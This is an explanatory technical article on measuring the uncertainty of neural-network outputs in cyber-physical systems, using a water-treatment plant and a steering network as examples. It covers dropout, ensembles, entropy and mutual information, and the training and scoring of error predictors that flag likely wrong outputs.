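# Using uncertainty measurements to predict when deep-learning components in cyber-physical systems are wrong

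## Deep learning in physical systems and errors that go unnoticed

A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a machine or plant in which software senses and controls physical processes. Examples include cars with driver assistance, drones, factory robots, power grids and water-treatment plants. Engineers increasingly put deep neural networks into these systems. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Networks can detect a pedestrian or a failing pump even when nobody has managed to write explicit rules for doing so. They also make mistakes, and because a wrong output usually has the same form as a right one, the software that receives it uses it as if it were correct.

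Researchers have tried to catch these mistakes while the machine is running. They measure how uncertain the network (the base model) is about each output and pass the measurements to a second model (the error predictor), which flags outputs that are probably wrong.

### Where networks sit in the loop

NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a cyber-physical system as a closed loop in which the system measures something about its surroundings, computes a response and acts, typically changing what it will measure next. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, divides the loop into five layers: perception (the sensors), communication, computation, control, and actuation (the motors, valves and brakes that do the physical work). A neural network usually belongs to the computation layer, where it turns raw readings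 into a judgement such as "this is a stop sign", though in some newer designs one network covers everything from the sensor data to the command. Its errors rarely stay in one layer because the layers depend closely on each other. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) points out that uncertainty can therefore spread through the whole system.

A small water plant in Singapore is a convenient example, partly because so many researchers use its data. The plant purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, according to *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a web page from iTrust, the research centre that built the plant. It draws raw water into a tank, disinfects it, passes it through fine filters, removes the chlorine with ultraviolet lamps and pushes it through reverse-osmosis membranes. The last stage stores the water and cleans the filters.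 Small industrial computers read the sensors and switch the pumps and valves, and an operator at a workstation can override them.

iTrust recorded the values of all 51 sensors and actuators in the plant for eleven days in 2015, and its researchers launched a total of 41 attacks over four of those days. *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports 946,722 records, one per second, each labeled "attack" or "normal". One attack aimed to overflow the tank in the first stage. A classifier for this plant takes the 51 values and returns one of the two labels. If it returns "normal" while the tank is overflowing, it raises no alarm.

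Models like this are now used outside test plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies, notes that some modern plant controllers run small pre-trained classifiers to detect anomalies or maintain a known safe state.

The control loop in a car runs much faster. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a network to turn the pixels of a single front camera directly into steering commands. Its only training signal was the human driver's steering angle, and nobody programmed it to recognize lane markings. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (2026) covers later networks that map several kinds of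 sensor data to driving actions. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), Tesla has put a camera-only version into production cars, where the human mostly supervises.

A steering network does not have to be badly wrong to cause trouble. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, worked out the margin for a car in the driving simulator CARLA. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on either side. A constant steering error turns the car a little further from the lane's direction with every moment that passes, so the sideways offset *y* grows with the square of the time *T*:

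y = v² T² Δδ / (2L)

Here *v* is the speed (8.94 metres per second, or 20 mph), *L* is the distance between the axles (3.005 metres) and Δδ is the steering error in radians. Ghalan and colleagues used one simulated road to calibrate how long such errors tend to last, then put the largest tolerable error at 1.2 per cent of a 70-degree steering limit, which is 0.84 degrees. For that error, the formula gives a time of about 1.85 seconds. The network issues five commands a second, so roughly nine slightly wrong commands in a row, all to the same side, are enough to take the car out of its lane. At twice the speed, the same error takes the car out of its lane in half the time.

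### Why a network always returns an answer

The water plant's network does classification (choosing one label from a fixed list), and the steering network does regression (returning a number on a continuous scale).

A classifier first computes one score for each class. Most neural classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class *i* is

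pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the plant's classifier computes a score of 2.0 for "normal" and 0.5 for "attack". The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, so the probabilities are 82 and 18 per cent. The classifier then returns the label with the highest probability. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) write this step as "arg max" in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*.

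Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the 82 per cent should not be read as the chance that the label is right. Scores of −8.0 and −9.5 also give 82 and 18 per cent, although both scores are very low. The probabilities also have to add up to 1 across the listed classes, so a state unlike anything in the training records is still labelled "normal" or "attack" unless the designers add a label for such states. Khokhar and colleagues cite a finding that networks of a common design almost always give high-confidence predictions far away from their training data. A wrong output with low measured uncertainty is a confident error, which is hard to detect with any method that relies on measuring uncertainty.

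A plain regression network gives even less information about its reliability. It returns an angle, such as three degrees to the left, with no probability attached, so engineers need another way to judge how far to trust it.

### Noise, ignorance and shifted data

Aleatoric uncertainty about an output comes from randomness in the world. For example, a level sensor's reading flickers as the water ripples, and if the true level lies on the border between normal and abnormal, more training data will not settle which label is correct. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Ghalan and colleagues trained some of their steering networks on clear conditions alone and others on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. For a network trained only on clear conditions, uncertainty in fog is largely epistemic, and the obvious remedy is to collect foggy images.

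The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unclear. Khan and colleagues, for instance, classify changeable weather as aleatoric, but as epistemic where developers have modelled it poorly or tested too little. Khokhar and colleagues observe that most uncertainty measures don't try to separate the two. This makes warnings less useful, because an operator who gets one would like to know whether to buy a better sensor or gather more data.

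Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data engineers used to train and tune it. Kühne and colleagues name drifting sensors, ageing equipment and communication noise among the common causes, and note that deep-learning models extrapolate poorly compared with physical models. For example, the level sensor in the plant's first tank might age and read a little lower every month. At first this makes no difference, but after a year the sensor might report six centimetres less than the true level. An ordinary state of the plant would then produce a combination of level, inflow and pump settings that appears nowhere in the training records. The classifier may start to raise false alarms, or it may label a real overflow as normal because the reported level still looks safe. In both cases it still returns a label and a probability, as it did before the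 sensor drifted.

Shift can occur even when all the hardware is working. One version of iTrust's recording begins while the plant is emptying its storage tank, so for half an hour the level changes with no water flowing in or out. Because this counts as maintenance outside normal operation, the centre also supplies a version without those 30 minutes. Removing them is reasonable, but the examples of normal operation used to train a classifier on that version then exclude a routine job.

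### Withholding a doubtful output

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Validator in Deep Learning Models for Cyber-Physical System Data* (Catak, Yue and Ali, 2022) presents a basic method for detecting errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. The method computes uncertainty metrics for each output of the base model, which are meant to be larger when the output is less reliable, and trains a second model to predict from these metrics which labels are wrong. When such an error predictor flags an output, the system can withhold it and fall back to a simpler controller or call a person.

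*Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* spells out what an ideal metric would do.

That 2021 paper defines it as a single number that always rises with the likelihood of a wrong label or, in regression, with the size of the error. With such a number, a fixed threshold would be enough to decide which outputs to reject. Real metrics don't track error this reliably, which is one reason to train a model to combine several of them. But this error predictor also learns from recorded examples, and the relationship between measured uncertainty and actual error may change under distribution shift. The ageing sensor that causes errors in the base model can therefore make the error predictor wrong too.

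In Khokhar and colleagues' terms, withholding a wrong output turns a content failure (a wrong value) into an omission failure (a missing value). For example, if a classifier is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and the error predictor flags 40 of the 50 errors along with 60 correct outputs, the system passes on 900 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. The error rate among the outputs passed on drops from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, but only 890 correct outputs get through, and the system has to manage without an answer 100 times.

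Withholding uncertain outputs can be worthwhile because software can easily detect a missing value and start a response that engineers prepared in advance, whereas a plausible but wrong value gives it no such signal. Khokhar and colleagues argue that a car can tolerate occasionally rejecting an uncertain reading of a traffic light, provided that a correct reading arrives early enough for emergency braking or evasive steering. For a pedestrian detector, they expect a rejection to trigger the emergency brake itself. Railway systems already treat a component as faulty if it produces no output for many cycles in a row, so a classifier that withholds outputs there needs surrounding software that can distinguish uncertainty from a fault.

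For industrial plants, CISA recommends thresholds at which the system reverts to conventional automation, and human intervention points wherever AI changes the control logic. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Human intervention suits slow processes, such as a tank that takes minutes to fill, far better than fast ones, such as a car that leaves its lane in under two seconds. According to CISA, false alarms can also cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, who may then make further mistakes.

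All these responses require a safe action that the system can take without the network's output. A car can often brake to a halt and a plant can often stop its pumps for a while, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Khokhar and colleagues therefore conclude that in aerospace a rejected output must lead to a routine that tolerates the missing output. Khan and colleagues describe a quadcopter that holds a height of ten metres by adjusting its throttle to a noisy altitude estimate. If a network supplied that estimate and an error predictor withheld it, the controller would still have to set the throttle a moment later, and cutting the power would make the drone fall. Its designers would therefore need a second source of altitude, or a cruder way of flying without an altitude estimate, that is reliable enough to use for as long as the warnings last.

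## How uncertainty in a network's output is measured

An error predictor uses a few numbers, called uncertainty metrics, about each output. Some come from probabilities that the base model already computes. Others require engineers to run the model repeatedly on the same input, or train several models, and measure how much the answers differ.

A made-up output from the water plant can illustrate most of the metrics. Suppose the plant's classifier has a third label, so that it chooses between A (normal), B (attack) and C (maintenance). During an attack, a single run gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08, so the classifier returns A when the right label is B.

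### Metrics from a single run

Prediction confidence is the highest class probability, p₍₁₎. The confidence margin is the gap between the highest and the second-highest, p₍₂₎:

confidence = p₍₁₎ = 0.48

margin = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎ = 0.48 − 0.44 = 0.04

Confidence is the highest class probability, and the margin is the difference between the two highest. The margin can add information only when there are three or more classes, because with two it always equals twice the confidence minus 1. For example, probabilities of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05 give the same confidence as 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, but the margin is 0.01 in the first case and 0.22 in the second. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) interprets a small margin as a sign that the input is close to the boundary between two classes, where a little noise could change the label.

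"Prediction confidence" means the highest probability in some papers and the margin in others. Zhang and colleagues call the margin the "prediction confidence score", and so does *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, which calls the highest probability "max-softmax". A threshold copied from a paper can therefore give different results depending on which measure it is applied to. For example, a rule that accepts outputs with a "confidence" above 0.3 would accept the plant's wrong label if "confidence" means the highest probability, but reject it if "confidence" means the margin.

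Entropy takes all the classes into account:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 when one class has a probability of 1. With three classes, it reaches its maximum of ln 3, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The unit is the nat because the entropy is calculated with the natural logarithm. The probabilities in the example have an entropy of about 0.92 nats.

These metrics take almost no computation, but they all come from one run with one set of weights, and another set that fits the training data equally well might give quite different probabilities. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) gave a digit classifier 12 images of the digit 1, each rotated further than the last. It labelled the sixth and seventh images as a 5. When they ran it 100 times on each image, with small random changes to the network each time, the probabilities for these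 two images could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so a high probability from any one run would have been little evidence that the label was correct.

### Monte Carlo dropout

The random changes came from dropout, which engineers originally used only in training. For each training example, the software picks units at random and sets their outputs to zero, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any few of them. The probability of switching off a unit is the dropout rate. Engineers normally turn dropout off when training ends, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on:

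1. Train one network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Give it an input, switch off a random set of units, and store the output.
3. Repeat this *T* times with the same input, picking a new random set each time.
4. Average the outputs and measure how much they vary.

The input and the trained weights stay the same throughout. Only the choice of units is random.

Researchers have not agreed on how many runs to use. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the average. Zhang and colleagues used 50 for simple images of digits and 100 for photographs. With few runs, vote shares are unreliable. If each run of the plant's classifier has a 50 per cent chance of voting B, the share of B votes is typically off by about 16 percentage points in ten runs, compared with 5 points in 100 runs.

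Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, and it keeps only one set of weights in memory. Its main drawback is that it is slow, since ten runs in a row take ten times as long as one. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the runs can happen in parallel, but a small on-board computer may not have the capacity for this. A steering network that issues five commands a second has at most 0.2 seconds per command for all of its runs. *Wasserstein dropout* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) mentions two variants that need less computation. One restricts dropout to the last layer, so the computer runs the rest of the network only once. The other replaces the random runs with a formula for the mean and variance, which requires further approximations.

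### Votes, entropy and mutual information

Suppose ten dropout runs on the plant's data give four votes for A, five for B and one for C. The variation ratio (VR) is the share of runs that do not vote for the most frequent class. A variant, the variation ratio for the original prediction (VRO), is the share that do not vote for the label from the original run without dropout:

VR = 1 − 5/10 = 0.5

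VRO = 1 − 4/10 = 0.6

VRO can never be smaller than VR, because no label has more votes than the most frequent one, but it can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the original label is wrong and every dropout run returns the right one. In the plant example, that would mean ten votes for B and none for A. VR would be 0, because all the runs return the same label, but VRO would be 1, because none of them returns the label that the system is about to use. The higher VRO only helps if the system uses the original label. Some designers use the average of the runs instead, which in this example would already have changed the answer from A to B.

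Vote counts ignore how close each vote was. If all ten runs gave 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08, all ten would vote A, and both ratios would be 0 even though the classifier can barely choose between A and B. Predictive entropy does register this hesitation. It is the entropy of the average probabilities, where p̄ᵢ is the mean probability of class *i* over the *T* runs:

PE = −(p̄₁ ln p̄₁ + p̄₂ ln p̄₂ + …)

With mean probabilities of 0.42, 0.46 and 0.12, the predictive entropy is about 0.98 nats, not far from the maximum of 1.10.

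A high predictive entropy can have two quite different causes, however. Perhaps every run hesitates, or perhaps each run is sure of itself and they contradict each other. Mutual information (MI) distinguishes the two by subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs:

MI = PE − (H(p⁽¹⁾) + … + H(p⁽ᵀ⁾)) / T

The table gives two sets of ten runs with the same votes and the same mean probabilities.

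| | Hesitant runs (A, B, C) | Confident runs (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Four runs that vote A | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Five runs that vote B | 0.38, 0.54, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.90, 0.04 |
| One run that votes C | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 |
| Mean probabilities | 0.42, 0.46, 0.12 | 0.42, 0.46, 0.12 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average entropy of the runs | 0.94 | 0.28 |
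| Mutual information | 0.04 | 0.70 |

VR, VRO and predictive entropy are identical in the two columns, and only mutual information differs. Mutual information can also miss uncertainty, because it is 0 whenever all the runs return the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are nearly tied.

### Variance for regression

A steering network has no classes to vote for, so engineers measure the variance of its outputs. If run *t* returns the value yₜ and the average is ȳ, then

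Var = ((y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (y_T − ȳ)²) / T

Suppose five dropout runs return angles of 2.0, 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.0 degrees to the left. The average is 3.0 degrees and the variance is 0.544, so the standard deviation is about 0.74 degrees. That is close to the constant error of 0.84 degrees that Ghalan and colleagues gave as the limit for their simulated car. But the standard deviation measures only how much the runs disagree, and all five could be wrong in the same direction.

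Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to the variance to represent noise in the data. The constant is the same for every output of a given network, so it does not change which outputs look most uncertain.

Dropout variance says little about noise that differs from one input to the next, such as the extra flicker in a camera image at night. Sicking and colleagues explain why. For a training example with the correct value *y*, the average squared error over the random runs is

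average of (yₜ − y)² = (μ − y)² + σ²

where μ is the mean of the runs and σ² their variance. Training minimizes the whole sum, so it reduces the variance at every training example, including the noisy ones. With plenty of training data the runs end up close together, even if the data are scattered widely.

### How the dropout rate changes the result

Engineers choose the dropout rate, and it affects every metric computed from dropout runs. If the rate for the plant's classifier were close to zero, each run would nearly reproduce the original outputs of 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08. All ten runs would predict A, and the variation ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0 even though the plant and the training data were unchanged.

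Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, calculated the effect for a very simple network, which adds up *K* units with equal weights. If the training values have an average of ȳ and the dropout rate is *p*, the variance after training is

Var = K p (1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

For 500 units and an average value of 10, this gives a variance of 0.050 at a rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5, so raising the rate alone makes the variance four times as large. The formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in them. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks on much noisier data, the measured variance at a rate of 0.2 rose only from 0.058 to 0.076.

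The formula also contains the square of the output value, so a network like this would seem less certain in a sharp bend than in a gentle one, even if it steered equally well in both. Larger networks with non-linear units behaved similarly in experiments. One of them had to learn a constant from noisy data. Training set all its weights to zero and stored the constant in a separate term that dropout does not affect, so its variance was zero despite the noise.

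Other results on the dropout rate are mixed. Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in one of their networks and found almost no difference in the resulting uncertainties once training had converged. But *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) reports uncertainty maps that changed drastically with the dropout rate, training length and network size. For cyber-physical systems, *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that monitoring quality depends on the dropout rate, which engineers often choose by trial and error.

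One remedy is to let the network learn the dropout rate. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), the best rate fell from nearly 0.5 with the smallest data set to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000 points, and the epistemic uncertainty shrank as the data grew, as it should. However engineers choose the rate, they need to keep it fixed once they have trained an error predictor on the metrics, because a variation ratio of 0.3 may be alarming at one rate and ordinary at another.

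### Deep ensembles

A good uncertainty metric should rise when the input is unlike the training data, but the variance from Monte Carlo dropout does not always do so. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained small networks on points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle. They compared these networks with Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to whole functions, and Bayesian neural networks, which assign probabilities to the weights. The uncertainty of both rose inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout variance stayed roughly constant throughout. In Gal and Ghahramani's own test, on measurements of carbon dioxide in Hawaii, dropout variance did grow beyond the training data, so the result seems to depend on the network and the task.

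When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starting weights, uncertainty increased in the gap, as it should, and the networks differed most where data were scarce.

Deep ensembles rely entirely on such differences. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give this procedure:

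1. Create several networks with the same structure, five by default, and give each one different random starting weights.
2. Train each separately on all the training data, in a different random order.
3. Run every network on each new input and average the probabilities.

Once training ends, each network always gives the same answer for the same input. The networks tend to agree where the training examples determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each network its own random sample of the data, containing only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, but this made the results worse.

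The metrics for classification are the same as before, with networks in place of dropout runs. VRO additionally requires the designers to name one network as the original. For regression, each network returns a variance as well as a value. Training minimizes

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where μ is the predicted value and σ² the predicted variance. The first term penalizes a network for predicting a large variance, and the second penalizes it for a small variance combined with a large error. The variance of the ensemble is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted values. If five networks returned the steering angles above, each with a predicted variance of 0.25, the total would be 0.25 + 0.544 = 0.794, or a standard deviation of about 0.89 degrees. Unlike dropout variance alone, this includes an estimate of the noise at each input.

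An ensemble of five networks needs five times as much training and storage as a single network. A network with 40 million four-byte weights occupies 160 megabytes, so five occupy 800. Each output also takes five runs. This is fewer than most people use with dropout, but the runs need either parallel hardware or five times as long as a single run.

The extra computation often improves results. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, tested both methods on synthetic road scenes in which the network had to label every pixel. If at most 5 per cent of the kept labels could be wrong, a plain network could keep 96.8 per cent of the pixels, ten runs of Monte Carlo dropout 94.3 per cent and an ensemble of four networks 98.5 per cent. Dropout did worse than the plain network partly because it made the labels less accurate. It did best at detecting kinds of object that were missing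 from the training data. With a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels, dropout wrongly flagged 49 per cent of the familiar ones, compared with 51 per cent for the ensemble and 57 per cent for the plain network. All three false-alarm rates are far too high for a machine that has to stop or call for help at every flag.

Lafage and colleagues also tested a "packed" ensemble, which fits several small networks into one and has a quarter as many weights as the full ensemble. It could keep 97.0 per cent of the pixels, only slightly more than the plain network.

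### Separating noise from ignorance

Researchers also use these metrics to separate aleatoric uncertainty (noise) from epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). They usually take predictive entropy as the total, the average entropy of the runs as the aleatoric part, and mutual information as the epistemic part. In the table, low-confidence runs would then indicate ambiguous data, while confident runs with conflicting predictions would indicate that the training data did not determine the answer. *probly* (2026) still describes this split as standard practice but cites work showing that it lacks several properties a principled split should have.

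*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists some of the faults. For example, mutual information is not at its highest under complete ignorance, and existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become little better than random when the data are noticeably ambiguous. The paper instead splits the variance for each class separately:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

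The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part. For class B in the table, the total is 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248 in both columns. The epistemic part is 0.007 for the hesitant runs and 0.194 for the confident ones, or 3 and 78 per cent of the total. Mutual information gives shares of 4 and 72 per cent, so the choice of formula makes little difference in this example.

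A bigger problem is that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty do not seem to measure different things in practice. According to *Position* (2025), the two are about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which should be an epistemic matter, and at predicting where human labellers disagree, which should be an aleatoric one. The paper concludes that an exact split is impossible.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that part of the reason is arithmetic. If all ten runs assign a probability of 1 to a single class, mutual information is 0 when they all agree and jumps to 0.33 nats when one of them picks another class. It can take a value in between only if at least one run spreads its probability over several classes, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The two parts are therefore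 linked when the aleatoric part is below ln 2 divided by the number of runs, or about 0.07 nats for ten runs. They proved that the boundary of the possible values has this shape for two classes, and their simulations support it for more.

This affects large networks most, because their predictions tend to be very confident. In tests on image classifiers with 4 to 41 million weights, the epistemic share fell as the networks grew, to about 20 per cent in the largest. The aleatoric part was often better than the epistemic part for detecting classes missing from the training data. Adding more networks to the ensemble raised the epistemic share and improved detection, but the two parts remained just as hard to separate.

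Training may also remove the differences that an ensemble is supposed to reveal. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that this can happen even when training correctly rewards accurate probabilities.

There is some evidence that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model that estimates them separately, using disagreement within an ensemble for epistemic uncertainty and learning aleatoric uncertainty from the data. The epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors. The aleatoric estimate tracked disagreement between human labellers, but only where the training data recorded that disagreement. Plant logs usually contain a single label for each second, so this approach would need new data. For an ordinary network, mutual information is best treated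 as a measure of disagreement between runs, and a low value is only weak evidence that the network has seen enough data.

### Confident errors

None of these metrics can detect an error if the network is consistently wrong. Suppose the plant's ageing level sensor reads too low while an attacker is making the tank overflow. The right label is B, but the classifier gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and all ten dropout runs return almost the same values. The confidence is 0.97 and the margin is 0.95. VR and VRO are both 0, the predictive entropy is about 0.15 nats and the mutual information is close to 0. Thousands of correct outputs on an ordinary day would have the same values, so any threshold that flagged this error would flag them too.

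An ensemble might not help either. If readings like these always came from normal operation in the recorded data, all five networks would have learned to treat them as normal.

Djupskås and colleagues produced errors of this kind in a second experiment by training a network on a surface with a hole in the data. Inside the hole, the network's errors were large, but its dropout variance was no higher than elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues searched for confident errors with an algorithm that repeatedly recombined images and added noise to them. The algorithm first reduced the margin until the classifier returned a wrong label, then increased the margin while keeping the label wrong, and finally reduced VRO. It found images that the classifier labelled wrongly with a margin above 0.7 and a VRO below 0.4. Because the images are artificial, they cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur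 in ordinary use.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, discusses an explanation that treats epistemic uncertainty as the sum of two parts, bias and variance. For squared errors, where *p* is the true probability of a class and p̂ the estimate of one network, it reads

average of (p − p̂)² = (p − p̄)² + variance of p̂

Repeated runs and ensembles measure only the variance. If the true probability of an attack is 0.9 and five networks all estimate it at 0.02, the variance is 0 and the bias term is 0.77. Nobody can compute the bias term while the plant is running, because the true probability is unknown.

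Engineers can check afterwards, on labelled data, whether the variance matches the actual squared error. Hoarau calls a model that passes this test epistemically calibrated, and proves that, in problems with two classes, the spread of such a model's estimates contains no information about the right label beyond what their average already contains. For an error predictor that already has the average, the spread is therefore useful only to the extent that the base model's uncertainty is miscalibrated.

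## How a second model turns the measurements into a warning

An error predictor is usually a small classifier that estimates the chance that an output is wrong. Engineers build it in six steps:

1. Train the base model, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on labelled data that played no part in its training.
3. Compute the uncertainty metrics for each output.
4. Compare each output with the correct label and mark it right or wrong.
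5. Train a classifier to predict these marks from the metrics.
6. On another set of labelled data, choose an operating point, which is the estimated chance of error above which the system flags an output.

For the water plant, one training example might consist of a confidence of 0.48, a variation ratio of 0.5 and the label "wrong". It does not have to include the 51 sensor and actuator values.

This approach needs a lot of labelled data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) started with 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a public collection with ten classes. It used 45,000 to train the base model and 2,000 to choose the model's best version. The remaining 3,000 were split equally between taking reference measurements inside the network, training error predictors and choosing operating points. The final test used a separate 10,000 images. No image had two roles, because models tend to do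 better on examples used to build them than on new ones.

Splitting plant records into training and test sets takes more care than splitting photographs. Records taken one second apart are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies in both sets. Engineers can avoid this by setting aside whole days or whole attacks for testing.

### Finding enough errors

The base model makes too few errors on its own training data for the second model to learn from, although reusing that data would be simpler. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019), a network that distinguished 100 kinds of object labelled 95.56 per cent of its training images correctly, but only 65.96 per cent of held-out images. At those rates, the network would make about 44 errors on a thousand training images and about 340 on a thousand held-out images.

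The metrics also differ on training data, because training raises the network's confidence on those examples. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) warn in *DEUP* that an error predictor trained on such data will generally underestimate the uncertainty of new outputs. When labels are scarce, they suggest a variant of cross-validation. Engineers split the data into, say, five parts, train a temporary base model on four, record its errors on the fifth, and repeat with a new split until they have enough examples. The drawbacks are that this requires extra training runs and that the errors come from temporary models trained on less data than the final one.

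A good base model makes few errors even on held-out data. Gogulapati trained error predictors on 1,000 images, and the base model was wrong on 76 of them, so a predictor that never flagged anything would have been right 92.4 per cent of the time. Giving errors more weight in training can counter this imbalance. So can SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class by interpolating between real ones. *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) used SMOTE to balance its data.

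However, balancing the training data distorts the estimated probabilities. If half the training examples are errors but only 7.6 per cent of outputs are wrong in use, an estimate of 50 per cent corresponds to an actual error chance of about 7.6 per cent. Engineers therefore need to choose the warning threshold using data with the natural share of errors.

### Scoring the warnings

Recall is the share of errors that the predictor flags, precision is the share of flagged outputs that are errors, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. The rejection rate is the share of all outputs that it flags and withholds.

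In Gogulapati's final test, the base model mislabelled 708 of the 10,000 images (7.08 per cent). One rule withheld every output whose entropy exceeded a threshold. Of the 8,482 outputs it accepted, 2.05 per cent (about 174) were wrong, less than a third of the original error rate. The other 1,518 outputs consisted of about 534 errors and 984 correct labels. That gives a recall of 75 per cent, a precision of 35 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 11 per cent and a rejection rate of 15 per cent.

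All of these numbers depend on the threshold, so researchers also use metrics that cover every threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.9233 in Gogulapati's test.

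AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common errors are, whereas AUROC does not. AURC is the area under a third curve, which plots the error rate among accepted outputs against the share of outputs accepted, and it is lower for better predictors. Of the three measures, AURC comes closest to what an engineer wants to know, which is how many outputs the system must reject to reach a certain error rate.

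### Straight and curved boundaries

If we plot each output with prediction confidence on the horizontal axis and variation ratio on the vertical axis, a threshold on confidence is a vertical line. The system flags every output to the left of that line, whatever its variation ratio.

Logistic regression can tilt the line. It adds up the metrics with learned weights and converts the sum into a probability. With made-up weights, for a confidence *c* and a variation ratio *v*, it might be

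s = 2 − 6c + 4v

chance of error = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The second model estimates a 75 per cent chance of error for the wrong label, which has a confidence of 0.48 and a variation ratio of 0.5. With an operating point of 50 per cent, the boundary for flagging an output is the line v = 1.5c − 0.5, where c is the confidence and v is the variation ratio. An output with a confidence of 0.6 is flagged if its variation ratio is above 0.4, but at a confidence of 0.8 the ratio has to be above 0.7. The error from the ageing sensor has a confidence of 0.97 and a variation ratio of 0, so the model estimates a 2 per cent chance of error and the output is not flagged.

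A support vector machine with a radial kernel compares each new point with selected training examples and gives nearby examples far more weight than distant ones, so its boundary can curve or even enclose a region. Simula-COMPLEX's *NIRVANA* (2021), the software for Catak and colleagues' method, uses this type. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the confidence is below 0.7. Each test splits the chart horizontally or vertically, so the boundary is made of small steps. Both types could learn that errors cluster in one small region surrounded by correct outputs, but with only 76 errors to learn from, an apparent cluster might be three or four errors that happen to lie close together.

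None of this flexibility helps unless the second metric contains information that the first one lacks. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied a metric closely related to the variation ratio. They altered each image slightly in six ways, such as rotating it by 2 degrees or adding a little noise, and counted how often the classifier kept its original label. They proved that an alteration can change the label only if

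z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ ≤ √2 · d

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the two highest scores before softmax and *d* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the scores. For scores of 2.0 and 0.5, *d* must be at least 1.06. The smallest sufficient change lowers the first score by 0.75 and raises the second by 0.75.

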